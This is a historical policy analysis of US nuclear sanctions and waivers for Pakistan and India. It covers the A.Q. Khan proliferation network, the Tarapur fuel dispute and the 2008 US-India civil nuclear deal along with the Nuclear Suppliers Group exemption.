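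Congress began to relax the sanctions within seven weeks. On 14 July it exempted agricultural credit, in time for American farmers to compete for a Pakistani order of 365,000 tons of wheat that closed the next day. The administration also said it would abstain on International Monetary Fund loans to Pakistan instead of opposing them. In October Congress gave the president power to waive many of the sanctions for a year, and in October 1999 it extended this power to all the sanctions, without a time limit. Clinton waived fewer sanctions for Pakistan than for India. Pakistan's army had just seized power, which triggered a separate ban on aid.

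In August 2001 President George W. Bush's administration was reviewing the sanctions, mainly to help India. After the attacks of 11 September, the United States needed Pakistan's help against al-Qaeda and the Taliban in Afghanistan. On 22 September Bush waived all remaining nuclear sanctions on India and Pakistan. In a two-sentence determination, published in the Federal Register as *Waiver of Nuclear-Related Sanctions on India and Pakistan* (2001), he certified that the restrictions on arms sales, military financing and sensitive exports "would not be in the national security interests of the United States".

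Nobody doubted in 2001 that Pakistan had nuclear weapons, and Bush could waive sanctions without denying it because the waiver was a judgment about American interests. The earlier Pressler certification had been a claim about Pakistan that intelligence could contradict. Secretary of State Colin Powell explained that "we will stand by our friends who stand by us," according to International Information Programs' *Bush Lifts Sanctions Against India, Pakistan* (2001).

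The waiver came when Pakistan badly needed money. The Carnegie Endowment put its external debt at $32 billion and estimated that debt payments took 60 percent of government revenue. The ban that followed the coup still blocked most aid, but Congress let the president waive it that October. Pakistan soon received $600 million in emergency economic support.

### Did aid buy restraint?

Reagan argued in December 1987 that military aid was the best way to dissuade Pakistan from acquiring a bomb. The reasoning, set out in a 1984 State Department intelligence report, was that conventional weapons could make Pakistan feel secure enough to find nuclear weapons less attractive.

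Pakistan's progress during those years is strong evidence that American aid did not restrain its nuclear program. In 1981 it did not have enough enriched uranium for a bomb. By 1987 it was enriching to weapons grade, in breach of its promise to Reagan, and by 1990 it had bomb cores. It kept its promise not to test, but it also went almost eight years without testing after the aid stopped, and tested only after India did. Pakistan may not have given up much by not testing. In 1979 its foreign minister, Agha Shahi, reportedly told American officials that the value of a nuclear capability lay "in its possession, not in its use."

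No record can rule out that Pakistan would have advanced even faster without the aid. American efforts to block its purchases abroad probably slowed it down, but those efforts did not depend on aid. The Reagan administration never presented Zia with Adelman's "stark choice", so it never learned whether he would have limited enrichment to keep the money. If Pakistan did stop producing highly enriched uranium, as it later claimed, it conceded more after losing American aid than it had while receiving it.

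The aid bought Pakistan's cooperation in Afghanistan. In 1986 British and Australian diplomats suggested that Pakistan would seek an accommodation over Afghanistan if the United States ended the aid. Reagan had a strategic reason to continue it, but that was not what the Pressler amendment required him to certify.

### What a waiver does to an automatic penalty

Representative Jim Leach identified a central weakness of these laws during the Pervez affair. He said the Solarz amendment put the administration in such a difficult position that a national security waiver was "virtually inevitable". The amendment's penalty was a complete end to aid, which no president was likely to accept during the Afghan war. Leach suggested a partial cut instead. A smaller penalty would have been easier for Washington to impose, so Pakistan would have had more reason to expect it.

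The Pressler amendment had no waiver, which put pressure on the president to certify that Pakistan had no nuclear device. Reagan's officials feared that if Pakistan told them the truth about its program, they would be unable to make the certification. Zia had promised not to "embarrass" the president, and both governments benefited from keeping the evidence ambiguous. Once the penalty took effect, the lack of a waiver limited what American officials could negotiate. Bartholomew could not offer to resume some aid in return for a halt in uranium production, because the law required Pakistan to have no device at all.

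The Glenn sanctions came closest to being automatic because they depended on a public event, a nuclear test, and the president could not waive them alone. Clinton imposed them two days after Pakistan's first tests. But Congress changed the law when the sanctions threatened American wheat sales.

Waivers were somewhat useful to Congress when they had an expiry date. In 1987, Reagan wanted to renew the Symington waiver for six years. Congress renewed it for about two and a half, after new aid commitments had stopped for nearly three months. The lapse delayed Pakistan's money, but Pakistan did not have to stop enriching uranium to get it.

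## The A.Q. Khan network after 2004

In September 2001 President Bush waived sanctions on Pakistan, which allowed American aid and arms sales to resume. On 4 February 2004 A.Q. Khan, who had built the country's enrichment plant, admitted on Pakistani television that he had sold nuclear technology abroad. His customers were Iran, Libya and North Korea, all of them American adversaries. Pakistan's president, General Pervez Musharraf, pardoned him almost immediately. The United States accepted the pardon and continued the aid. It imposed no sanctions for the nuclear sales until January 2009.

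### From buyer to seller

Khan left the Netherlands at the end of 1975, probably with centrifuge designs, assembly instructions and a list of about 100 suppliers. Breivik and Toft (2007) describe in *The A. Q. Khan network* how he bought equipment for Pakistan's plant from European firms, often through friends from his student days. In the mid-1980s he began ordering about twice as many parts as Pakistan needed. Western intelligence services reportedly could not understand why, but he had most likely started buying for resale.

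Members of the network secretly removed centrifuges that Pakistan had retired and sold the parts to Iran, according to Dawn's *Khan network supplied n parts made in Europe Southeast Asia*. For larger orders, Khan hired workshops in several countries, each making only certain parts. The workshops sent the parts to a third country, usually the United Arab Emirates, under false end-user certificates (documents that name the buyer and the purpose). In Dubai, Khan's deputy, the Sri Lankan businessman Buhary Seyed Abu Tahir, used a computer company as cover for the shipments and payments. The customer then assembled the centrifuges.

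This arrangement exploited gaps in export law. Most Western countries controlled the export of centrifuges and their major parts, but not of many basic components. The network also bought items that fell just short of the controlled specifications. In December 2001 Tahir signed a $13 million contract with a Malaysian company, Scomi Precision Engineering, for 25,000 aluminum components. The company's employees told the police they thought the parts were for the gas industry in Dubai. American officials reportedly doubted this. The Malaysian police maintained that their country had no duty to check such exports.

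### What each customer bought

The table draws on Breivik and Toft and on *Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2009), a secret State Department cable to American embassies that was later leaked. The P-1 was Pakistan's older centrifuge, with an aluminum rotor, and the P-2 was a more advanced one with a steel rotor.

| Customer | Period | Main purchases |
|---|---|---|
| Iran | 1987 to 1999 | P-1 and P-2 designs, parts for about 500 P-1s, instructions for casting uranium metal into hemispheres |
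| Libya | 1997 to 2003 | 20 complete P-1s, parts for 200 more, some of the parts for 10,000 advanced centrifuges, about 1.5 tons of uranium hexafluoride, a bomb design |
| North Korea | Late 1990s | About two dozen centrifuges, with drawings and technical data |

Iran paid around $3 million for a set of designs in a Dubai hotel room in 1987, according to openDemocracy. It had trouble building centrifuges from them and resumed contact with the network in 1993 to buy machines and parts. These purchases became the basis of the enrichment program at Natanz. Iran has told the IAEA that it never asked for the casting instructions it received, which are useful mainly for making bomb cores.

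Libya ordered a complete enrichment plant, large enough to produce material for about ten bombs a year. RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux* points out that each of the plant's 10,000 centrifuges had more than 100 components, so Khan had to obtain roughly a million parts. The Bush administration valued the deal at $100 million. The bomb design seems to have been a Chinese one from the 1960s that China had given Pakistan.

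North Korea denied buying enrichment technology, but Musharraf later acknowledged the sale. Pakistan was buying North Korean missiles in the same years, and some analysts suspect that it paid for them with centrifuges, though Musharraf said it paid with money. If the analysts are right, the Pakistani state was a party to the deal and Khan was not just a corrupt official. Khan also appears to have offered a bomb design to Iraq, which turned him down because it suspected an American trap.

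### Watching, then seizing

American intelligence had followed Khan since the 1970s, when it persuaded the Dutch authorities not to arrest him so that it could keep monitoring him. A Dutch court sentenced him in his absence to four years in prison in 1983, but the case collapsed two years later because he had never properly received the summons. Robert Einhorn, a senior State Department nonproliferation official until August 2001, told the Los Angeles Times for *A High-Risk Nuclear Stakeout* that Washington could have stopped the network at any time. Officials debated whether to act or to keep watching until they could destroy it completely, and "the case for waiting prevailed."

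Officials who defended this decision said it led to the seizure that exposed Khan. In October 2003, American and British intelligence followed a shipment of centrifuge parts from Malaysia to Dubai and onto a German-owned ship, the BBC China. German and Italian authorities stopped the ship on its way to Libya. The manifest listed the cargo as used machine parts (Bush, 2004, *Remarks at the National Defense University*). But by then Iran had received its centrifuge parts, and Libya had received its first shipment six years earlier.

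The seizure made denial much harder, but it was not the only reason Libya gave up its weapons programs that December. Libya was already negotiating with Britain and the United States about them. It then handed over the bomb design and named its suppliers. When the BBC China eventually reached Libya, the Libyans reported a crate of centrifuge parts that the searchers had missed.

Iran was also under pressure to identify its supplier, because IAEA inspectors had found traces of highly enriched uranium on its centrifuges. Iran blamed contamination from Pakistan to show that it had not enriched the uranium itself. A Pakistani official said Iranian representatives came to Islamabad in the fall of 2003 to warn that they would have to admit receiving help from South Asia.

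Years of general American complaints had won no concessions from Musharraf. Secretary of State Colin Powell then telephoned him and said that Washington was "going public with this in a few weeks". Pakistan detained Khan, who took full responsibility in a televised confession and denied that the government had authorized the sales. Musharraf gave him a conditional pardon and kept him under house arrest.

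### What Washington asked of Pakistan

Bush described the network at length in a speech on 11 February. He said Musharraf had promised to share everything he learned about it, but VOA noted that Bush did not mention the pardon. The White House also avoided asking publicly whether Pakistan's government or army had been involved, according to Yourish and D'Souza's *Father of Pakistani Bomb Sold Nuclear Secrets*.

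In June 2004 Bush named Pakistan a "major non-NATO ally", a status that makes it easier to buy American military equipment but carries no promise of defense. For fiscal year 2006 the administration asked Congress for $698 million in aid to Pakistan, part of a five-year package worth $3 billion. The Congressional Research Service reported that some members of Congress feared Washington would again be too dependent on Pakistan to confront it, as in the 1980s. They proposed making the aid conditional on help with the nuclear investigation.

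Pakistan refused to let American officials or the IAEA interview Khan. Under a compromise, the agency could submit written questions and Pakistani officials would report his answers. Some questions reportedly went unanswered, and outsiders could not tell whether the answers were complete or came from Khan.

Bush was more critical in private. The White House's *Memorandum of Conversation* (2005), which the National Security Archive obtained through a lawsuit and published in December 2025, records his meeting with the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, on 16 September 2005. Bush told Putin that he kept reminding Musharraf to pass on what Khan and his associates had said, and added, "Either he's getting nothing or he's not being forthcoming." But in January 2009 the State Department instructed its embassies to say that the United States did not need direct access to Khan to learn about his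 dealings.

That answer was only partly convincing. Investigators had other sources, including Libya's documents and Tahir's statements to the Malaysian police. But according to the same cable, nobody knew whether Khan had other customers. Interviews with people in the network had also proved useful. Libya first told the IAEA that it had decided in 1995 to pursue enrichment with Khan's help. According to the Arms Control Association's *Libya Adds New Pieces to Its Nuclear History*, members of the network contradicted this, and Libya then admitted that the contacts had begun about a decade earlier. Khan could have helped inspectors check Iran's account in the same way.

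He might also have known who had copies of the bomb designs. Arab News reported in 2008 that the IAEA had found that the network passed much of its material to customers in electronic form. Removing the equipment from Libya did not eliminate copies held elsewhere.

### Prosecutions in other countries

Pakistan questioned between 11 and 25 employees of Khan's laboratory but prosecuted none of them. By early 2007 eight other countries had charged about 15 people, and the punishments ranged from fines to a little over seven years in prison. The longest sentence went to Rainer Vollmerich, who had falsified export papers to ship German goods to Pakistan through South Africa. A Dutch court gave four months in prison and a large fine to Henk Slebos, a Dutch friend of Khan's from university who had supplied Pakistan for decades despite repeated official warnings.

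Several cases against people accused of supplying Libya went badly. A German court had to restart the trial of the engineer Gotthard Lerch because of procedural mistakes, and sentenced him to five and a half years in 2008. South African courts gave Gerhard Wisser and Daniel Geiges suspended sentences, although Geiges had admitted on television that he helped build a small centrifuge plant he knew was for Libya. Malaysia detained Tahir without trial and later released him.

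Prosecutors in one country often needed evidence from another. Germany asked four governments for legal assistance in the Lerch case, but none had answered by 2007. Switzerland also failed to get the help it requested from the United States in its case against the engineer Friedrich Tinner and his sons, Urs and Marco. Some speculated that the Tinners had made a deal with the CIA. A Swiss court convicted all three in 2012, but none had to return to prison. Intelligence agencies had helped to expose the network, but their need to protect sources made it harder to punish its members.

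### The sanctions of January 2009

On 12 January 2009, eight days before Bush left office, the State Department announced sanctions on 13 people and three companies. Its formal notice, *Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2009), lists three Pakistanis, including Khan. The other people were Turkish, British, German, Malaysian, Swiss and Sri Lankan, and the companies were Turkish and South African.

The US government could no longer buy from anyone on the list. It also froze any American assets belonging to ten of the individuals and barred imports from all 16 for two years. These penalties would matter to an engineering firm with American customers but probably not to a retired scientist in Islamabad. The State Department expected journalists to ask whether the sanctions were "toothless" and told its embassies to reply that the sanctions would expose those involved and deter others.

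American officials could impose sanctions without a criminal conviction. The list included Peter Griffin, a British businessman, and his son Paul, although investigations of them had ended without prosecution and Peter denied any part in the wider network. It omitted the Tinners and Slebos. The department planned to say "no comment" if asked whether it had spared the Tinners because they had spied for the United States.

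Khan Research Laboratories, the state institution where Khan had worked, was also missing from the list, and the department would not explain why. It said it had not sanctioned any governments because the laws it was using did not target them. Other laws, including the Symington amendment on enrichment trade, do target governments. By treating the sales as Khan's private business, Washington avoided having to decide whether the amendment applied to Pakistan again.

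A Pakistani court ended Khan's house arrest in February 2009, but the authorities still restricted his movements. By then he had withdrawn his confession. Firstpost's *‘Junta with nuclear weapons’* (2025) quotes a 2008 interview in which he said he "took the whole blame" to save his country. He died in October 2021. On the fifth anniversary of his death, the state broadcaster Radio Pakistan's *Death anniversary of nuclear scientist Dr Abdul Qadeer Khan today* (2026) credited him with making Pakistan's defense "invincible".

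### Did the Pakistani state escape a reckoning?

The official American position in 2009 was that Pakistan had denied any involvement and that Washington had "no information to refute this". Two former American officials had already given accounts that suggested otherwise. Henry Rowen, an assistant secretary of defense, said that Pakistan's army chief, General Mirza Aslam Beg, told him in 1990 that Pakistan would share nuclear technology with Iran if it did not get enough American support. Beg denied making this threat. Robert Oakley, a former ambassador, said that Beg told him in 1991 of an understanding with Iran to trade nuclear help for oil and conventional weapons.

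These accounts do not prove that the government approved the sales, and Prime Minister Benazir Bhutto said she had opposed nuclear exports. But Khan used cargo planes and moved large quantities of equipment out of a program that the army guarded. In 2000 his laboratory handed out brochures for nuclear goods at an official arms fair in Karachi, and its staff said the government had approved everything for export. Breivik and Toft conclude that few people believe Khan acted without at least tacit acceptance from powerful officials.

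Washington had strong reasons to avoid a confrontation with Pakistan. It needed Pakistan for the war in Afghanistan and the hunt for al-Qaeda. Musharraf had survived two assassination attempts in December 2003, and humiliating Khan, a national hero, could have weakened the president further. Washington was also secretly helping Pakistan secure its nuclear weapons, and a serious break might have ended that work. Pakistan also cooperated to some extent, confining Khan and tightening its export controls. By 2009, the United States believed that his network had stopped operating.

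Critics argued that Washington was repeating an old mistake. The Arms Control Association accused the Bush administration of putting short-term goals with Pakistan ahead of fully breaking up the network. This criticism is most persuasive on access to Khan. Powell's call had shown that Musharraf would respond to a specific threat, and the aid package gave Washington further leverage. But allowing an interview with Khan would have been a much bigger concession than arresting him. Khan had reportedly said in his confession that two former army chiefs knew about the North Korean deals, and Musharraf himself had led the army since 1998. Musharraf might have refused an interview even if it meant losing some aid.

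Pakistan also faced fewer legal consequences than its buyers. The IAEA's board could find Iran and Libya non-compliant, but Pakistan was outside the NPT and had broken no treaty commitment by selling to them. Any penalty for the Pakistani state therefore depended largely on the United States.

### Resolution 1540 and other reforms

Bush had proposed a Security Council resolution on proliferation in September 2003, a few weeks before the BBC China seizure. The Council, which included Pakistan as a temporary member that year, adopted it unanimously as Resolution 1540 on 28 April 2004. The resolution requires every state to outlaw the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons to non-state actors, control exports and secure sensitive materials. It binds states outside the NPT, and it removed the excuse Malaysia had given for not checking what its factories exported. A Council committee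 reviews what each government has done, but the resolution sets no penalties for failing to comply.

Resolution 1540 defines a non-state actor as a person or organization acting without a state's lawful authority. Khan fits this definition if the official Pakistani account is true. If the army approved his sales, they were closer to trade between governments, which the resolution addresses less directly.

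The United States also expanded the Proliferation Security Initiative, a voluntary arrangement it had launched with ten other countries in 2003 to intercept weapons shipments. The IAEA set up a unit of about six specialists to study covert nuclear trade. Bush wanted the Nuclear Suppliers Group to refuse enrichment and reprocessing technology to any country that did not already have full-scale plants. In 2011 the group instead adopted a list of conditions for such sales.

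## India: fuel cut-offs after 1974 and the exemption of 2008

India obtained its first reactors openly, from governments that wanted to promote civilian nuclear power, and used one of them to make a bomb. For most of the next 30 years the United States restricted nuclear trade with India, hoping to bring all its nuclear facilities under inspection. President George W. Bush reversed this policy in 2005 and offered India nuclear trade without requiring inspection of all its facilities.

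### The explosion of 1974

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device underground in the Rajasthan desert. The Wisconsin Project's *India Nuclear Milestones* gives yield estimates of 8 to 12 kilotons, somewhat less than the Hiroshima bomb's. The Indian government called it a "peaceful nuclear explosion", the usual term for a blast meant for civil engineering work such as digging a canal.

The plutonium came from CIRUS, a research reactor that Canada had supplied. According to Stewart (2025), in *Finally a functional regime*, the reactor came without safeguards partly because Canada agreed to the sale before the IAEA existed. CIRUS needed heavy water, which the United States agreed to provide in 1956. In *Indian Nuclear Explosion*, a cable from the day of the test, Schneider (1974) noted that India had promised to use this water for research and other "peaceful purposes".

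India maintained that an explosion could be peaceful and that it had therefore kept its promise. The State Department had already rejected this argument in October 1970, when it told India that a peaceful nuclear explosion was indistinguishable from a weapons test and would be incompatible with the two countries' nuclear agreements. Canada's prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, also warned India not to use Canadian plutonium in any nuclear device.

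The test still surprised American officials. The National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011) attributes this to low interest among senior officials. In January 1972 the State Department's intelligence bureau warned that India could probably hide its preparations because American agencies were paying little attention. In August a joint estimate put the chances that India would decide to test at "roughly even". Reporting on the subject then declined for 20 months. A review after the test found that the evidence available in 1972 had justified odds of 60 to 40 in favor.

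Officials had considered how to respond to an Indian nuclear test before it happened. *National Security Study Memorandum 156* (1972), prepared by representatives of five agencies, set out three options: public displeasure with few penalties, an end to nuclear and space cooperation, or a broad campaign that would also cut economic aid. The representatives judged American influence over India to be marginal, but warned that if Washington seemed to acquiesce, other countries close to a bomb might expect equally mild treatment. Henry Kissinger received the study in September 1972 and did not act on it.

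The day after the test, Kissinger (1974) chose the mildest option. He cabled from the Middle East that a worldwide reaction would "antagonize India to no benefit" and would have little effect on other countries' programs. Officials could answer questions about the test but were not to volunteer anything.

The United States did not protest about its heavy water either. Henry Rowen, then a Stanford professor, told the U.S. Senate (1980) that an Indian ambassador had falsely described the bomb as entirely Indian, and that the State Department had at first supported this claim. Washington did ask for and receive an assurance that India would use American reactor fuel only in the power station it was meant for.

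### The founding of the Nuclear Suppliers Group

Kissinger was more willing to act on exports if other governments shared the work. In August 1974 he told his staff that he did not want the United States "charging around the world, like Don Quixote", and he approved a secret meeting of the main exporters. According to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014), the United States invited Britain, Canada, France, Japan, West Germany and the Soviet Union.

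France was the hardest to persuade. It had refused to sign the NPT, and it feared that buyers would see the group as a cartel. Japan and West Germany were unlikely to join without France, so Kissinger promised the French foreign minister that the group would decide only by consensus, which gave every member a veto.

The members agreed on guidelines in 1975. A buyer's government had to promise not to use imported items in any nuclear explosion, which closed the loophole that India had used. Exporters could sell listed items only under IAEA safeguards, and members were to show restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology.

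The United States, Britain and Canada wanted to go further and require "full-scope" safeguards, which cover every nuclear facility in the buyer's country. France refused. British officials suggested a compromise extending safeguards to any plant that handled safeguarded material, but American officials doubted that France would accept that either.

The group published its guidelines in February 1978 and then stopped meeting until 1991. Stewart argues that it was an incomplete regime until the 1990s and that the gap did harm. Britain knew by 1976 that Pakistan was buying uncontrolled dual-use goods, for example, but had no forum to coordinate a response. The group adopted full-scope safeguards only after inspectors uncovered Iraq's secret program. Until then, the United States applied a stricter rule than some of its main competitors.

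### The 1978 Act and the Tarapur reactors

President Carter signed the Nuclear Nonproliferation Act on 10 March 1978. It required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear exports, to refuse reactor fuel to any non-nuclear-weapon state without full-scope safeguards. This included India, which lacked such safeguards and counted as a non-nuclear-weapon state because its test came after the NPT's 1967 cutoff. The Act allowed a two-year grace period. After that, the president could override the NRC on grounds of nonproliferation or national security, unless both houses of Congress voted to stop him within 60 days of session.

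This conflicted with a 1963 agreement in which the United States promised to supply all the enriched uranium for two American-built reactors at Tarapur, near Bombay, for 30 years. India agreed to use only American fuel there, to accept safeguards on it and not to reprocess it without American consent. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India* (2012) calls the fuel guarantee an anomaly, since other American agreements reportedly contained none.

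India argued that a law passed in 1978 could not cancel a contract made in 1963. American environmental groups replied that a fuel sales contract India signed in 1971 required it to comply with American licensing laws. Both arguments had some merit, and no court settled the question.

Carter at first had reason for optimism because India's prime minister from 1977, Morarji Desai, publicly renounced further nuclear explosions. In 1978 Carter approved seven tons of fuel, and the House rejected a resolution to block it by 227 votes to 181, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *Uranium Export to India* (1978). Senator John Glenn accepted that shipment because the State Department expected a breakthrough on safeguards. None came, and in 1980 Indira Gandhi, who had ordered the 1974 test, returned to power and would not rule out another test.

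By then India had applied for two more annual shipments, in September 1978 and August 1979. On 16 May 1980 the NRC's commissioners unanimously declined to license them because the grace period had ended. The State Department argued that the fuel still qualified, since India had planned to ship it before the deadline and American delays had prevented this. But a department official had told Congress in 1978 that the actual shipment date would count.

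On 19 June 1980, Carter overrode the NRC and authorized the export of about 40 metric tons of nuclear fuel to India. In *Export of Special Nuclear Material and Components to India* (1980), he wrote that the shipments would keep talks with India going and preserve American controls on the fuel already there. He also wanted better relations with India after the Iranian revolution and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Carter insisted that he was not setting a precedent, because he considered the fuel within the grace period.

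At the Senate hearings that week, Rowen pointed out that the used fuel at Tarapur contained more than 1,000 kilograms of plutonium, about 125 times the IAEA's significant quantity. India said it would be free to do as it liked with this material if the United States stopped supplying fuel. Rowen called this blackmail and noted that American controls would lapse in 1993 anyway, so each shipment would only add to the problem.

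Richard Betts of the Brookings Institution also expected India to take control of the used fuel after a cut-off, so he wanted the shipments to go ahead. He thought that stopping them would not delay an Indian weapon. He also thought it would show other countries that the United States could change its terms mid-contract, which would give them a reason to build their own enrichment and reprocessing plants.

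In September the foreign affairs committees of both houses voted against the shipments, and on 18 September the full House did the same, by 298 to 98. The State Department's *Editorial Note* records that Carter then telephoned wavering senators from Air Force One. On 24 September the Senate allowed the shipments by 48 votes to 46. According to ThePrint, 31 Democrats and 17 Republicans voted with Carter.

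India received only one of the two shipments. The Reagan administration took office in January 1981 and told India that American law prevented further deliveries. In July 1982, when Gandhi visited Washington, the United States proposed that France supply the fuel instead and that the rest of the 1963 agreement stay in force.

India's foreign minister, P.V. Narasimha Rao, explained the arrangement to the upper house of parliament that October, as recorded in the Rajya Sabha's *Supply of Nuclear fuel for the Tarapur Atomic Power Plant* (1982). France did not object to India reprocessing the fuel, but had begun asking for safeguards to continue after 1993. Rao said that India had refused this condition from the United States and would refuse it from France. France agreed before the end of the year to take over the supply. In 1983 Secretary of State George Shultz promised India safety-related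 reactor parts if it could not buy them elsewhere, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Shultz pledges India parts for A-unit if it needs them* (1983).

### Why the cut-off did not move India

The Reagan administration obeyed the 1978 Act but helped India avoid its consequences. India therefore had little reason to accept full-scope safeguards, which would have meant giving up its option to build nuclear weapons.

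Withholding fuel from Tarapur was also a poor way to put pressure on India's weapons program. The station burned low-enriched uranium to produce electricity. India made its weapons plutonium in CIRUS, and later in a larger reactor, Dhruva, both of which ran on natural uranium that India could mine itself. A fuel shortage at Tarapur could therefore reduce Bombay's electricity supply without slowing the weapons program. One member of parliament said in 1982 that the station was running at only 40 to 50 percent of capacity.

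The United States had much less leverage over India than over South Korea. No American troops protected India, and India had signed a friendship treaty with Moscow in 1971. When Canada stopped its nuclear supplies after the 1974 test, the Soviet Union supplied India instead. American pressure also tended to strengthen Indians who favored a bomb. In 1972 the American embassy in New Delhi had advised that outsiders could do nothing to change India's nuclear policy.

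The fuel cut-off poorly explains why India waited 24 years before testing again. Desai had renounced further explosions while American fuel was still arriving, and according to the National Security Archive, India made the basic decision to produce weapons in the 1980s, after most of the fuel had stopped.

Isolation made India's program slower and more expensive. Between 1982 and 1987 India smuggled in heavy water from the Soviet Union, China and Norway through a German broker, according to the Wisconsin Project. French fuel deliveries ended after the 1963 agreement expired in 1993, by which time France had also accepted full-scope safeguards. When Russia shipped fuel to Tarapur in 2001, Washington accused it of violating the suppliers' rules, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Ships Nuclear Fuel to India*. The restrictions had not changed India's weapons policy, but by the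 mid-2000s the country was short of uranium, which made lifting them a valuable thing for Washington to offer.

### From the 1998 tests to the Hyde Act

India's tests of May 1998 created another legal obstacle, because the Atomic Energy Act ends nuclear exports to any non-nuclear-weapon state that explodes a device after March 1978. Clinton also imposed sanctions, which Bush waived in 2001. After the tests, Strobe Talbott, the deputy secretary of state, held long talks with Jaswant Singh, one of India's most senior ministers. Talbott wanted India to sign the treaty banning nuclear tests and stop producing bomb material, but India did neither.

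Bush stopped making these demands. On 18 July 2005 he and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced that the United States would seek "full civil nuclear energy cooperation" with India. Bush promised to ask Congress to change American law and other suppliers to change the international rules.

The Atomic Energy Act already allowed the president to exempt a 123 agreement from the requirement for full-scope safeguards if he found that insisting on it would seriously harm nonproliferation or endanger security. The Hyde Act, which Bush signed on 18 December 2006, gave him a special waiver for India instead. It also exempted India's past nuclear explosions from the rule on testing.

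Bush could use the waiver only after certifying that India had met several conditions. It had to present a credible plan to separate civilian from military facilities, negotiate safeguards for the civilian ones and make progress on an Additional Protocol. It also had to tighten its export controls, help stop the spread of enrichment and reprocessing, and support talks on a treaty to end the production of bomb material. Finally, the Nuclear Suppliers Group had to agree to exempt India. The Act did not require India to join the NPT or stop making bomb material in the meantime.

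Senator Tom Harkin wanted another condition requiring India to fully support American efforts to contain Iran's nuclear program, but the final law only required the president to report on the subject. India had already voted with the United States when the IAEA's board found Iran non-compliant in September 2005.

### Fourteen reactors out of 22

India and the United States agreed on the separation plan in March 2006. India would place 14 of its 22 power reactors, including some still under construction, under safeguards by 2014. Six of the 14 were already under safeguards or due to be, so the plan added eight.

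| Type of facility | Civilian | Outside the civilian list |
|---|---|---|
| Power reactors | 14 | 8 |
| Fast breeder reactors, which can produce more plutonium than they consume | None | 2 |
| Research reactors | None of the main plutonium producers | CIRUS (closed in 2010), Dhruva and one planned reactor |
| Enrichment plants | None | All |
| Reprocessing plants | One, under its existing limited safeguards | All others |
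| Heavy water plants | 3, without routine safeguards | 3 |

India's division of its nuclear facilities into civilian and military was partly artificial. It kept some facilities off the civilian list only because they were near military ones, and the eight excluded power reactors would keep supplying electricity to the public. India alone would decide whether to list future reactors as civilian.

Opponents of the plan also worried that imported fuel would free India's limited supply of uranium for weapons. As a hypothetical example, suppose India mines 300 tons a year, while the 14 civilian reactors need 250 tons and the other eight need 150. India is then 100 tons short, even before it fuels any weapons reactors. If it can import the 250 tons for the civilian reactors, the other eight use 150 tons of Indian uranium and the remaining 150 tons are available for weapons. Safeguards on imports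 could not by themselves prevent the deal from helping India's weapons program in this way, even if inspectors accounted for every gram of imported fuel.

India's new safeguards agreement had other weaknesses. Its preamble allowed India to take undefined "corrective measures" if foreign fuel supplies stopped, which critics read as permission to withdraw reactors from inspection. Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's director general, answered that the specific clauses on termination overrode this general language. India's Additional Protocol mainly required it to report its nuclear exports and left out most of the provisions that help inspectors find undeclared nuclear work.

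The Communist and other left-wing parties whose votes kept Singh's government in office thought the deal would tie India too closely to the United States, and they withdrew their support in July 2008. The government narrowly survived a vote of confidence on 22 July, and the IAEA's board approved the safeguards agreement on 1 August.

### The suppliers' waiver of September 2008

Bush now needed the consent of all 45 members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, some of which strongly supported the NPT. Several members, including Austria, Ireland and New Zealand, wanted the exemption to ban sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology and to end automatically if India tested another weapon. The American draft contained neither condition. It was even weaker than the version Washington had circulated in 2006, which would have allowed exports only while India continued to meet all its commitments.

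The members failed to agree at a meeting on 21 and 22 August and met again in early September. On 5 September India's external affairs minister, Pranab Mukherjee, issued a statement reaffirming India's voluntary moratorium on testing. Several governments later said that the statement had persuaded them to drop their objections. But the Congressional Research Service points out that Mukherjee promised nothing new. On 4 September a spokesman for his party had said that India would test "a hundred times" if its national interest required.

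The group approved the exemption on 6 September. The final text described it as "based on" India's existing commitments, which each side could interpret differently. New Zealand declared that an Indian test would make the exemption void. Ireland said it understood that no member currently planned to sell India enrichment or reprocessing technology. These statements recorded the objections but were not binding. If India tests, the members can agree to stop supplies, but only by consensus, so a single government could keep the trade open.

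American diplomats had also pressed the reluctant governments directly, and the objectors would have had to take responsibility for blocking the most important American initiative toward India in decades. They did gain something in 2011, when the Nuclear Suppliers Group made NPT membership one of its conditions for sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology. India is not a member of the treaty.

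Congress moved quickly once the suppliers had agreed, waiving its usual 30-day consultation period. Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice won over Howard Berman, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, by promising to seek a restriction on enrichment and reprocessing sales. The House approved the agreement by 298 votes to 117 and the Senate by 86 to 13, and it took effect on 6 December 2008.

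The terms on both sides addressed issues from the Tarapur dispute. India obtained American support for a reserve of reactor fuel that could protect it from another cut-off. Congress insisted that the reserve be no larger than the reactors reasonably needed. It also declared that if the United States stopped its exports to India, it would try to keep other suppliers from replacing them. Reagan had allowed such a replacement in 1982. In 2010 the Obama administration gave India advance consent to reprocess American-origin fuel in two new plants under safeguards. The United States had resisted such reprocessing for decades.

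### What the deal delivered

American companies expected large orders. In September 2008 India's foreign secretary promised in writing that India would buy at least 10,000 megawatts of American reactor capacity for two sites. No American reactor has started up in India since then.

India's liability law was a major obstacle. Under the usual international rule, the operator of a nuclear plant pays for accident damage and victims cannot sue its suppliers. India's parliament passed a stricter law in August 2010, which allowed the operator to recover money from a supplier whose faulty equipment had caused an accident. Many Indians felt that the American company Union Carbide had escaped responsibility for the 1984 gas leak at its plant in Bhopal, which killed thousands of people.

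French and Russian officials also objected to the law, but Russia was already building two reactors at Kudankulam under an older agreement and later added more. The American company Westinghouse signed a preliminary agreement with India's state nuclear operator in 2012 but did not reach a construction contract in the years that followed. The reasons included liability, the high price of Westinghouse's reactors, and the company's bankruptcy in 2017. India signed the international convention on compensation for nuclear accidents in 2010 and ratified it in 2016, but kept its own rule on supplier liability.

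India replaced the law in December 2025. Under the new act, an operator can recover money from a supplier only if their contract provides for it or if someone caused the damage intentionally. This change removes American suppliers' main legal complaint, 17 years after the agreement took effect, but Westinghouse and others still have to compete on price. The act also lets private Indian companies build and run nuclear plants, which had been a state monopoly.

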